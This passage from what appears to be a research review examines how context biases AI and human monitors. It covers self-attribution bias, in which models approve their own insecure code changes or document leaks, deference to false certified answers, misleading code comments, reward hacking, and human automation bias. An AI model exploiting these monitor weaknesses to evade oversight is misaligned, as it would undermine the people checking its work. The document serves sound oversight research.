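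These losses overstate the damage to the models' judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 76% of vulnerable files after the assurance, down from 97%, but it also cleared 45% of fixed files, up from 4%. Its ability to tell the two apart, measured by d′, rose from about 0.23 to 0.57, although d′ is imprecise when a model flags nearly every file. Many of the lost detections had also missed the actual vulnerability. Alexopoulos and colleagues read the explanations that models gave without any assurance and found that between 46% and 71% of the correct flags, depending on the model, were about an unrelated problem.

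*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) found no such effect. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, searched 100 short code samples for a vulnerability, first without comments and then with misleading ones. Detection changed by −4 to +5 points, and no change was statistically significant. With misleading comments, the eight models together lost 48 detections and gained 53.

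The result is good evidence that false reassurance does not mislead models on every kind of code. But Thornton wrote the samples for the experiment, each with one known flaw, and the commercial models found 89% to 96% of the flaws when the code had no comments. Liu and Gao used real functions, in which DeepSeek-chat found only 45% of the vulnerabilities without notes. A comment probably has little effect on a model that easily recognises a textbook flaw. The models tested by Shahriar and colleagues were also less affected on flaws with a familiar pattern. Thornton also had no safe samples and so couldn't tell a robust model from one that flags almost everything.

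The same limitation applies to Thornton's finding about true signals. Thornton gave four of the models findings from ordinary security scanners as hints to verify, and their detection rate reached 96.9%. They caught 27 of the 57 flaws that models had missed when the code had misleading comments, whereas Liu and Gao saw no such gain from true notes. But every sample in Thornton's test was vulnerable, and Thornton had confirmed beforehand that scanners could detect every flaw, so a model could have scored perfectly by agreeing with each hint.

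### Actions that appear to be the monitor's own

Where work appears in a conversation can reassure a monitor, even if no one has said the work is safe. If a developer asks a coding agent to write a fix and then asks "how risky was that?", the fix is in one of the model's own turns, but if the developer pastes the fix into a new conversation, it is in the user's turn.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared these arrangements in ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the baseline, the model rated an action that appeared in the user's turn of a new conversation. In the "previous turn" condition, the same action appeared as the model's earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" condition, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply. The actions included fixes for real software problems, insecure code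 that models had written after reading malicious instructions in a project's files, and simulated office tasks in which an assistant could leak confidential documents.

The models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve an insecure code change when the change appeared to be its own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, but at 0 when the leak appeared to be its own action. Reversals this large were rare, but shifts toward leniency were five to ten times as common as equally large shifts toward strictness. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

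Khullar and colleagues could check whether each software fix worked by running the project's tests. They measured a monitor's performance by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen working fix above a randomly chosen broken one. When the monitor rated its own fixes, its AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline (a new conversation), 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition (the same reply as the fix).

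This is a different kind of harm from the one Shahriar and colleagues found. AUROC depends only on how a monitor ranks the fixes, so it would not change if the monitor raised all its ratings by the same amount. Here the ratings of broken fixes rose more than those of working ones, and the monitor became worse at telling them apart. The ratings of working fixes may have risen less partly because they were already high.

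Stating who wrote the code had much less effect. When the code stayed in the user's turn, a model's average ratings usually differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the code to that model, to another model, or to no one. A developer who tested for favouritism only by changing the stated author in the prompt would therefore miss most of it.

Tests on stored examples can also miss this bias. It was strongest when the model had produced the action itself, and it often disappeared when researchers placed another model's work in the monitor's own turn. For software fixes by another model, the monitor's AUROC was 0.99 even in the previous-turn and same-turn formats. A developer who tested the monitor on a fixed collection of other models' code would therefore expect almost perfect performance but get an AUROC of 0.89 in use. However, in simulated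 computer tasks that the researchers wrote, some models still gave lower risk ratings to actions placed in their own turns, even though they had not produced those actions.

The ten models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the tasks were short, so the size of the effect in current agents that work for hours is unknown. A simple remedy is to copy the action and its context into a new conversation before asking for a rating. Developers may be tempted to ask a follow-up question instead, because reusing computation from the original conversation makes the check cheaper. A new conversation removes only the bias from the action's position, so any mistakes the monitor shares with the agent remain.

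## Reference answers given to monitors of reasoning

A monitor may also receive the official answer to the problem that another model was trying to solve, which is nearly always correct. Test problems usually come with official answers, so researchers who evaluate monitors often include the answer in the prompt. This makes the task easier than the one they want to test, because the monitor can compare the last line with the official answer instead of checking whether each step of the argument holds.

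In an example from *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a model asked for the area of a circle of radius 2 mistakenly uses the circumference formula and gets 4π, which happens to be the right area. When experts read a large sample of models' solutions to science and maths problems, 17% had a correct answer and a faulty derivation. Reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by a route its designers did not intend, also produces output that looks acceptable. In both cases, only someone who examines the process will find the problem.

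### From no answer to a certified one

Yeadon and colleagues measured how much of a monitor's apparent skill comes from having the reference answer. Three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each solved 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems, and numbered their steps. Any errors in these 237 solutions were the models' own, not planted by the researchers. Physicists annotated 174 of the solutions, two AI models debated all of them, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. Of the solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer and a false step, and 24 had a right answer but a false step.

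Eight monitors, ranging from the small Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, then said whether each solution contained a false step and which one came first. They did this in four conditions:

- Blind: the monitor sees only the problem and the solution.
- Unverified answer: it also sees the reference answer, with a warning that the answer may be wrong.
- Certified answer: it sees the same answer, described as known to be correct, and a reminder that a right answer can follow from a false step.
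- Revision: it gives a blind verdict, then sees the certified answer and may change its mind.

| Condition | Balanced accuracy | First false step named correctly | False steps caught behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.637 | 26% | 52% |
| Unverified answer | 0.712 | 29% | 49% |
| Certified answer | 0.796 | 38% | 44% |
| Revision | 0.783 | 42% | 49% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound solutions passed. Guessing scores 0.5. On this measure alone, the certified answer made the monitors much better.

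Almost all of the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with a wrong final answer. Monitors flagged 29.9 percentage points more of these solutions when given the reference answer, and every monitor caught at least 85% of them. Qwen3-32B caught 96%, close to Fable 5's 99%, although its verdicts without the reference answer had been barely better than guesses. With the reference answer, a monitor can detect a mistake by comparing the two answers, without reading the derivation.

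When a solution reached the right answer through a false step, the certificate did not help monitors catch it. The share they caught fell by 8.3 percentage points (95% interval: −19.6 to +3.0), a decline that could be due to chance. Monitors also passed more of the sound solutions, which nearly offset this decline, so balanced accuracy across all solutions with a right answer rose only from 0.586 to 0.597. A matching answer mostly made monitors less willing to flag a solution, which signal detection theory describes as a higher criterion.

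The rule mentioned earlier, which only compares final answers, has a balanced accuracy of 0.888 on the full set. However, it misses all 24 errors in reasoning that reached a right answer, and it can't locate any error.

The certificate made the monitors better at naming the first false step, but the share of faulty solutions they flagged too late, at a step after the first error, also rose from 21% to 35%. We would expect this if they worked backwards from a wrong conclusion, although the experiment can't establish that they did.

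The group of 24 is the weakest part of the evidence, because the lead author had to settle 16 of the labels and most of the errors did little harm to the argument. Eight were in abandoned lines of thought or were later corrected, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation that did not affect the result. Only two solutions reached the right answer without a valid argument for it. In one, the question was whether a mute on a violin's bridge moves a resonance frequency up or down. The model correctly said "down", but its reason was that the amplitude falls. None of the 237 solutions came from a model trying to hide misconduct, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a monitor would miss deliberate sabotage.

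### Swapping the certificate

Solutions with wrong answers may differ from the others in ways unrelated to the certificate. Yeadon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that changed only the certified answer and kept the solution the same. It used seven of the monitors, leaving out Kimi K3 because its output was more random.

In one half of the experiment, monitors reviewed 82 solutions with wrong answers and were told that each solution's own answer was the certified one. This cut the share flagged by 65.9 percentage points compared with a true certificate and by 38.9 points compared with blind review, so the false certificate did more than remove the help that a true one gives. In 177 cases, a monitor reviewing blind had correctly identified the first false step. Monitors passed the solution in 2 of these cases when given the true certificate and in 98 (55%) when given the false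 one.

In the other half, the researchers took 50 sound solutions and gave the monitors a wrong answer, which another model had given to the same question, as the certified one. Flags rose by 58.0 points. Monitors could have objected to the final line alone, but in 83% of the newly flagged cases they blamed a step in the middle of the solution. The researchers had labeled those steps correct, so the monitors had invented faults to explain the mismatch.

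| Monitor | Blind balanced accuracy | Faulty solutions flagged: true to matching false certificate | Faulty solutions flagged: blind to matching false certificate | Sound solutions flagged: true to conflicting false certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.525 | −20 | −18 | +21 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.528 | −56 | −23 | +46 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.540 | −74 | −24 | +72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.595 | −81 | −59 | +66 |
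| Grok 4.3 | 0.632 | −79 | −27 | +72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.795 | −72 | −57 | +63 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.844 | −79 | −64 | +66 |

The last three columns give changes in percentage points. Even the two best monitors flagged far fewer faulty solutions when given the matching false certificate. Fable 5 fell from 83% when blind to 19%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 84% to 27%. Both fell below the blind rate of every other monitor in the experiment. DeepSeek V4 Flash's rate changed least because it flagged nearly everything regardless of what it was given.

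### Judging first and seeing the answer later

Revision after a blind verdict might keep the monitor's own reading of the argument and add the information in the certificate.

The certificate mainly helped monitors drop false alarms. With it, they withdrew flags on sound solutions 41.4 percentage points more often than in the control, where they reconsidered without seeing any answer. But they also withdrew correct flags on solutions with a hidden false step 18.9 points more often.

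Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B withdrew their flags about equally often whether or not the solution contained an error. Among the monitors with enough cases to judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at distinguishing solutions with errors from those without.

Monitors also added flags when revising, and these again depended on the conclusion. Of the solutions they had passed when blind, they newly flagged 94% of those with a wrong answer and 18% of those with a hidden false step. These figures are not adjusted for the control. Monitors were best at naming the first false step when revising. Their balanced accuracy was slightly lower than when they had the certificate from the start, because they flagged more sound solutions, perhaps because they kept some of their blind false alarms.

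### When it makes sense to trust the certificate

Yeadon and colleagues point out that a monitor may be acting rationally when it relies on a certificate it believes. Their data support this. Of all 237 solutions, 45% contained a false step, compared with 16% of those that matched the true answer and 100% of those that did not.

That is reason enough for an average monitor to drop a flag when the answers match. The blind error rates imply that, among solutions with a right answer, it would flag about 12 faulty and 45 sound ones, so only about one flag in five would be correct. Fable 5, by contrast, wrongly flagged only 5 sound solutions when blind, and it correctly flagged more than 5 faulty solutions that had a right answer. Even if it fully trusted the certificate, it had reason to keep most of its flags, but it dropped most of them when the false certificate matched the solution's answer.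 The comparison rests on about a dozen solutions, but it suggests that Fable 5, the strongest monitor, deferred more than the evidence justified.

Trusting reference answers completely is risky because they are sometimes wrong. Of the 99 physics questions that the researchers examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically defective, and the researchers corrected the ones they kept before running the monitors. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, confirming 668 as published, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 unresolved. Many revisions concerned the wording or the worked solution, but when the official answer was defective, it was usually incorrect. When the answer key is wrong, a model that makes the same mistake produces a natural version of the matching false certificate, while a model that answers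 correctly produces the conflicting kind.

An earlier study of exam marking found similar deference. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) had five models mark 1,151 answers to school and university physics questions. The average error of their combined marks was 12.7% of the marks available without a solution, 8.3% with the official solution and 31.6% with a corrupted one, for instance with a sign flipped. The models sometimes gave almost no marks to a correct answer because it differed from the false solution. They still ranked better answers above worse ones fairly well. The deference was partly due to the prompt, which told the models to compare each answer strictly with the solution.

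However, models do not always follow a reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, asked 13 models whether short factual answers matched a reference, and replaced some references with false ones. With false references, GPT-4o's accuracy at this matching task fell from 98.5% to 49.8% on one set of science questions, because it often relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference. Judges are presumably harder to mislead when they already know the answer, which they often won't on a frontier physics problem. But GPT-5 lost less than 3 points, so it followed false references almost as reliably as true ones. Lee and colleagues count that as success because the judge's only job was to compare, but it would be a weakness in a monitor of reasoning.

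### Scores measured with the answer in the prompt

When a monitor has the reference answer, its published score reflects both its ability to check an argument and the information in the answer. The score is a fair estimate for a monitor that will have reliable answers in use, but it is much less informative about one that watches an agent at work, where nobody yet knows the right outcome. When Yeadon and colleagues showed their monitors one step at a time, with no answer and no view of later steps, balanced accuracy was 0.614. Part of the drop from the ordinary blind condition may have occurred because the monitor could raise a false alarm at every step.

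An overall score can hide a monitor's weakness on solutions that reach the right answer by luck. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, where the prompt includes the reference answer, the open model GPT-OSS-120B judged 82% of all solutions correctly but only 46% of those with a right answer and a faulty derivation. The second figure is lower than it would be on ordinary solutions because the researchers used the same model to select hard cases, keeping only those on which its judgments were inconsistent across eight tries.

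Even with access to the answer, GPT-OSS-120B could still check reasoning well enough to be useful. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base twice, once with rewards for right answers alone and once with rewards only when GPT-OSS-120B also approved the derivation. The second version averaged 47.1% across seven benchmarks, against 43.2% for the first, although it did worse on one. But access to the answer does make the overall score a poor measure of how well a model checks arguments.

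*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests in which such scores turned out differently. In the first, a GPT-5.4 monitor was given the correct answer and had to tell whether a misleading appeal to authority had changed a model's answer. It was right in all 22 cases, but so was a rule based only on the final answer, so the result gives no evidence that the monitor used the reasoning.

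In the second, a jury of three OpenAI models judged analyses of possible security flaws, given the code and the reference answer. The analyses came from three models, and the jury labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect. It unanimously accepted one that blamed a buffer overflow on null characters embedded in a string, although the functions involved all stop at the same null character. A human expert with the same material rejected it. The jury always had the reference, so the test can't show whether the reference caused these errors, but it does show that supplying one doesn't guarantee a careful check.

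Li and colleagues propose that researchers state which property they claim to have measured, what the monitor saw, and which links between the evidence and the claim they tested and which they assumed. Yeadon and colleagues ask more specifically for a blind score, separate results for right and wrong answers, and how often the monitor finds the actual error. They also recommend the certificate swap, a test that needs no solutions or labels beyond those for the original evaluation. If the swap changes many verdicts, the score depends on the supplied answer as well as on the reasoning.

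## Human reviewers who see a machine's flag

The closest published parallel to a person checking a monitor's flags comes from advertising. The company Anoki uses generative models to turn online shops' product pages into short video adverts. AI monitors list possible defects in each advert, and a person decides whether it is fit to use. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) compared reviews done with and without these findings on the screen.

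### Adverts with and without the findings

Each advert lasts 15 seconds and has four or five scenes. For each scene, reviewers judge whether the product matches the photographs in the shop's catalogue. The defects can be small, such as a suitcase wheel in the wrong place or an extra pocket on a pair of trousers. One monitor compares the clip with the catalogue photographs and lists apparent errors. The reviewer must give each finding a thumbs up or thumbs down, and a thumbs up copies the finding into the reviewer's own answer.

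Five of the company's reviewers reviewed 120 adverts with the findings on the screen. Two people later reviewed 60 of those adverts (280 scenes) without any findings. One was new to the adverts, and the other had reviewed the same 60 with the findings about two weeks earlier. The table gives the share of scenes they marked as showing the product wrongly.

| Reviewers | With findings | Without findings |
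|---|---|---|
| Majority of the original reviewers | 58% | – |
| New reviewer | – | 33% |
| Returning reviewer | 57% | 19% |

A majority of the original reviewers marked 58% of scenes, while the two reviewers who worked without findings marked 26% on average. The main result is the gap between these figures, which is 31 percentage points when calculated from unrounded values (95% interval 24 to 39). However, this compares a majority vote with an average of individuals, and on 20 of the 60 adverts the "majority" was the returning reviewer alone. Comparing that reviewer's own two passes is cleaner and gives a gap of 38 points.

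The pass without findings came second, so memory of the findings should have narrowed the gap, but boredom could have widened it. The returning reviewer's median time per advert fell from 4.4 minutes over the first 20 to 1.5 minutes over the last 20, and the share of scenes marked fell from 25% to 12%. But fading attention can't explain most of the gap, because the same person had marked 61% of scenes in those first 20 adverts when the findings were there.

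Reviewers also agreed with one another more when they saw the monitor's findings. The two reviewers who worked without them agreed about the product only slightly more than chance (a kappa of 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). The original reviewers, who saw them, scored 0.61 on a related measure. Where several people had reviewed a scene, 26 of the 29 product problems that the monitor had not flagged were marked by only one reviewer, compared with 30 of the 260 that it had flagged. Some of this agreement may only mean that reviewers accepted the same findings.

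Reviewers accepted 75% of the product monitor's findings. In a separate set of 120 scenes, which people had labelled before any monitor existed, 26 of the monitor's 56 flags were correct, a precision of 0.46. The two sets probably differ, because the monitor flagged 70% of scenes in the review round and 47% in the labelled set. The gap between the acceptance rate and the precision therefore doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers accepted many false findings.

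If the monitor's error rates were the same in the round as in the labelled set, about 65% of the round's scenes were defective and about 84% of the monitor's flags were right, which would make the reviewers slightly too sceptical. If the round had the same share of defective scenes as the labelled set (24%), at most about a third of the flags were right, and reviewers accepted more than twice as many findings as they should have. Nobody labelled the round's scenes blind, so the study can't show which is true. As Agarwaal and colleagues acknowledge, it also can't show how many of the extra marks were real defects that people overlook without help, and how many reviewers made out of deference to the monitor.

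Reviewers clearly did not accept every flag, since they rejected 153 of the 187 (82%) from a monitor for mispronounced words. That rate seems about right, because a listener who checked 70 such flags blind, in a separate sample, found that only 21% were correct. Anyone can check such a flag by replaying one word, which is easier than comparing the shape of a moving product with several photographs.

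### One suggestion, or arguments about several

Researchers can measure over-trust only if they know which suggestions are wrong. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) therefore deliberately put errors into the suggestions. They studied the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to let users report illegal content and explain why it is illegal.

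In the experiment, 450 participants in Germany looked through a mock social media feed of 12 posts. Two posts were illegal, and participants had to choose the provision of German law that each one broke. A third of the participants worked without AI. Another third saw one provision highlighted, with a short rationale. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none highlighted. In both AI groups, the advice was right for one illegal post and wrong for the other.

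| Form of advice | Correct choice when the AI was right | Correct choice when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One highlighted provision | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against several | 82.0% | 74.0% |

The second format favored the wrong provision by giving it the stronger supporting arguments, but people still resisted that provision far better than when it was highlighted as the answer. When the advice was correct, people did slightly better with the highlighted answer, though that difference could be due to chance. Taking both differences at face value, highlighting a single answer produces more correct reports than the second format only if the AI is wrong less than about 14% of the time. The arguments also took longer to read, with a median decision time of 236 seconds when the advice was correct, compared with 204 for the highlighted answer.

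Wrong suggestions did the most harm when they were near misses, such as incitement to crime for a post that incited hatred. Suggestions that were related but too broad did less harm, and irrelevant ones, such as a law on private images, did the least. A good classifier's mistakes are more likely to be near misses than absurdities, so as a classifier improves, reviewers may find its remaining errors harder to catch.

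The arguments improved people's choice of provision but not their written explanations, which two trained raters found no better with either form of AI advice than without any. The experiment can't show whether advice leads people to report harmless posts, because the researchers excluded participants who reported them.

### Faces and fingerprints

In the face-matching experiments by Barragan and colleagues described earlier, an algorithm's random verdicts influenced people more when one of the faces wore a mask. When masked pairs showed different people, participants wrongly judged them a match 13% of the time after a verdict of "different people" and 33% of the time after "same person". Correct matches rose only from 52% to 59%. Participants were less accurate with masked faces and relied more on the algorithm, but they were no less confident.

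In a second study, also with masks, Barragan and colleagues told participants how often the algorithm was right. The algorithm's verdict shifted the criterion by 0.16 when the stated accuracy was 65% and by 0.25 when it was 95%, compared with 0.45 in the first study, where participants were not told the accuracy. This suggests that stating an error rate reduces a verdict's influence, although the two studies had different participants.

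People can shift their criterion in response to an algorithm's verdict without over-trusting it. In the standard model of signal detection, the best criterion is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio that a judge should require from their own evidence, divided by their sensitivity, d′, which was 0.95 for these participants. If an algorithm is right 65% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the person's, its verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. Changing the verdict from "different people" to "same person" should therefore shift the criterion by 2 × ln 1.86 / 0.95, or about 1.3. The participants' criterion shifted by 0.16, about an eighth of that. They gave the verdicts less weight than the stated accuracy justified, perhaps because they noticed that many were wrong.

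When police search a database for an unknown offender's face, facial recognition software gives the examiner a list of candidates rather than a single verdict, often with a score and personal details for each. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, gave 149 members of the public two such lists, each with three candidates, none of whom was the offender.

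In one list, the three candidates' faces had randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a seven-point scale, people rated the face with the highest score as most similar to the offender (4.21, against 3.58 and 3.20). But when asked to name the offender, those who chose someone picked the three candidates almost equally often. The face with the highest score always came first on the page, so its position may explain some of the difference in ratings.

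In the other list, the random information was biographical. One candidate was said to have committed similar crimes, another to have been in prison at the time, and the third to have served in the military. Of the people who named someone, 51% chose the man with the similar crimes, 26% the prisoner and 23% the veteran. Biographical information suggesting guilt thus changed identifications, although the numbers in the first list had not. Stewart and Kukucka caution that the second task may have been harder, because most participants were white and the second list showed black faces, while the first showed white faces.

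Professionals are susceptible too. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment that shuffled the results of a fingerprint database search before examiners saw them. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and declared it a match more often, whether or not it was one. In a 2006 study by Dror and Charlton, fingerprint examiners heard that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi, then looked again at prints they had already judged. They changed 17% of their earlier judgements. Examiners sometimes change their judgements without any new information, so what they heard may not explain every change.

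### When expertise helps

The largest effects come from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). For each one, they saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system, then assigned their own. The categories came from BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

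| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience roughly doubled radiologists' resistance to wrong suggestions, but even the most experienced got more than half of those cases wrong. The table compares accuracy after wrong suggestions with accuracy after right ones, so part of the drop comes from losing a correct hint. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the AI was simulated, so the figures can't be applied directly to practice. The AI's 30% error rate is also high, but readers who met errors less often might have been even less prepared for them.

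Experience protected readers more fully in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) with and without an AI's markings. Of the scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without the markings and 23% with them. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for the most experienced. Some of the false findings were harmless variations in anatomy, such as a small funnel-shaped widening where one artery leaves another. A reader who has seen many of these can recognize what the AI has mistaken for an aneurysm.

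The experience that helps reviewers resist a misleading flag can be specific. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with trainee radiologists, misleading AI output nearly halved early-stage trainees' accuracy on cancers. Advanced trainees, who had completed a dedicated period in breast imaging, were as accurate with misleading output as with correct output.

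General skill seems to protect people less. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025), Curley, Breese and colleagues showed 195 people clips of someone walking down a corridor and then asked whether a face belonged to that person. Some clips came with a statement that the face did or did not match. People with a better memory for faces were no less affected by the statements, although only one participant scored high enough to count as a "super-recogniser". Stewart and Kukucka also cite a study in which misleading information affected experienced crime scene investigators as much as students. They point out that experience improves accuracy only if people learn which of their decisions were wrong. A reviewer of AI agents who never finds out whether a dismissed flag was correct may therefore not become more accurate, even after years of practice.

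Reviewers at every level of skill are most easily swayed by a flag when the item is ambiguous. Irrelevant case details influence examiners more when fingerprints are difficult, bite marks are distorted or lie detector charts are inconclusive. Under Bayes' rule, even a perfect reasoner would show this pattern. For example, a reviewer might start from even odds and see a flag with a likelihood ratio of 18 in favour of danger. If the reviewer's own reading makes the action 50 times as likely to be safe as dangerous, the flag still leaves the odds at about 3 to 1 in favour of safe. If the reading favours safety by only 3 to 1, the same flag makes danger 6 times as likely as safety. When the flag is a mistake, a reviewer of an ambiguous item has little evidence of their own with which to reject it.

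Good advice can improve results for the same reason. Technology Networks' *AI Support Improves Accuracy in Breast Cancer Screening* describes a 2025 study in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and detected cancer more accurately with AI support than without it. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* reports that eye tracking showed them giving more attention to suspicious areas with AI support, which may explain the improvement. In Curley and colleagues' experiment, correctly telling people that the face matched made them faster and more accurate. However, the earlier study by Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' accuracy on average.

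A second reader's contribution may depend on whether the first reader was an AI or a person. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), a radiologist made the final decision after a first reading by either an AI or another radiologist. The second reader raised the share of cancers caught from 84.3% to 90.7% after a radiologist, but only from 83.6% to 85.2% after the AI. Second readers also removed many of the AI's false alarms, raising the share of healthy women correctly cleared from 71.5% to 79.5%, but overall accuracy was still lower after the AI (80.8%) than after a radiologist (85.0%). The figures for cancers are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 76% to 91% for the AI alone.

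### A queue of flagged items

Even when a designer hides every label, the referral itself is still a signal, and people reviewing a queue of flagged actions expect to find bad ones.

Some adjustment for the flag is correct. In the worked example, 1% of all actions were bad, but 15% of the flagged ones were. A reviewer who knows this needs 18 times less evidence to judge a flagged action bad than to judge a randomly chosen one bad. For a reviewer with the blind reviewer's sensitivity (a d′ of 2.12), this lowers the best criterion by ln 18 / 2.12, or about 1.36. A system that then combines this reviewer's verdict with the flag will count the flag twice, just as it would if the label had been on the screen.

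Reviewers rarely know the true share of bad items, so they have to estimate it from the cases they see. In *Modeling sequential context effects in diagnostic interpretation of screening mammograms*, Alamudun, Paulus and colleagues (2018) explain that people notice how common a type of case is in a sequence and adjust their expectations, which matters most for borderline cases. They had ten readers judge 100 mammograms in random order and found that a reader's earlier decisions and eye movements helped predict the next decision. The evidence is modest. Adding the previous case improved predictions for the newest trainees and the experts, but not for the trainees in between.

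People miss a larger share of bad items when those items are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for target objects in cluttered images like those from airport baggage scanners. The searchers' miss rate was much higher when few images contained a target. When almost every search finds nothing, people give up sooner and require more evidence before they report a find.

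A filter makes bad items more common in the reviewer's queue, which should help, but the increase is often small. Wolfe, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), gives the example of breast screening in North America, where about 0.4% of women screened have cancer. If an AI cleared half of all mammograms, the rate among the rest would still be only about 0.8%. Bad items can be even rarer in the queue from a loose filter on an AI system. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack and the filter flags a tenth of all traffic, at most one flagged conversation in 1,000 is an attack. A reviewer working through that queue may start out suspicious because every item is flagged, then become lenient after dismissing hundreds.

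Most experiments on medical readers avoid this problem. For example, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used one healthy case for every cancer. Such tests may therefore understate how many bad items people miss in ordinary work.

People can also apply a category more broadly when examples of it become scarce. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked people to say whether dots were blue or purple. As blue dots became scarcer, people began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Their judgments shifted similarly when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became scarcer. A reviewer of AI agents might start to flag untidy but harmless actions when dangerous ones become scarce.

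The two results may differ because the tasks differ. In Wolfe's task, the target is either in the image or not, and a tired searcher can fail to see it. Levari's participants saw every item clearly and had to decide where a category ended. Checking a long log for one malicious command resembles Wolfe's task, while deciding whether an agent exceeded its user's permission resembles Levari's. A long series of harmless cases could therefore make the same reviewer miss hidden attacks and treat borderline conduct as a violation.

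### What the machine did not flag

A reviewer who sees flags on some items also learns something about the unflagged ones. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 experiment by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham that measured this. Ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool, which marked suspicious regions and gave each a score. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

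Eye tracking showed that readers made fewer and shorter fixations on these cases when they used the AI, which fits the idea that they searched less carefully where it had marked nothing. But the changes were small (0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47), and readers may also have seen the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

Surprisingly, readers did better with the AI even on healthy cases that it had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% with the AI and 21% without it. One healthy mammogram had three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked it when working alone, but only two did so with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them. A flag can have this effect when it shows the reviewer that the AI detected the suspicious region but gave it a low score. The readers always used the AI second, so some of the change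 could also come from having seen the cases before.

These readers could see the whole image, but many systems save time by asking people to look only where a monitor has flagged something. In the advert study, reviewers had to answer every question about every advert, including whether the script made unsupported claims. They marked a script problem in 88 reviews, and in 60 of those the script monitor had found nothing. The company would have missed all 60 if it had asked the question only when the monitor flagged the script.

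In *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* (2026), doctors never saw the eye images that the AI cleared, so they could not correct its misses. The workflow caught significantly fewer cases of diabetic eye disease and age-related macular degeneration than doctors who read every image. Setting the AI to clear fewer images recovered some of the missed diabetic disease for little extra work. For macular degeneration, doing so sent far more images to the doctors but recovered few missed cases.

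## Outside evaluators who start from the developer's report

Like the doctors in that workflow, an outside evaluator of an AI company may see only part of the evidence. A nonprofit such as METR may be free to publish any conclusion and still know little about a company's models beyond what the company chooses to show it.

Companies often show evaluators their own verdict first. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a long section on misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The section makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that unknown severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient. It also contains an overall assessment of the risk and a review of that assessment by Anthropic's model, Claude. An evaluator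 who reads the section sees the question already divided into parts, with the company's answer to each.

### Money, publication and evidence

An evaluator is financially independent if it would not lose income over an unwelcome finding, and editorially independent if the developer cannot block or alter what it publishes. It is informationally independent if it can look for evidence the developer did not pick out and can form a view without starting from the developer's.

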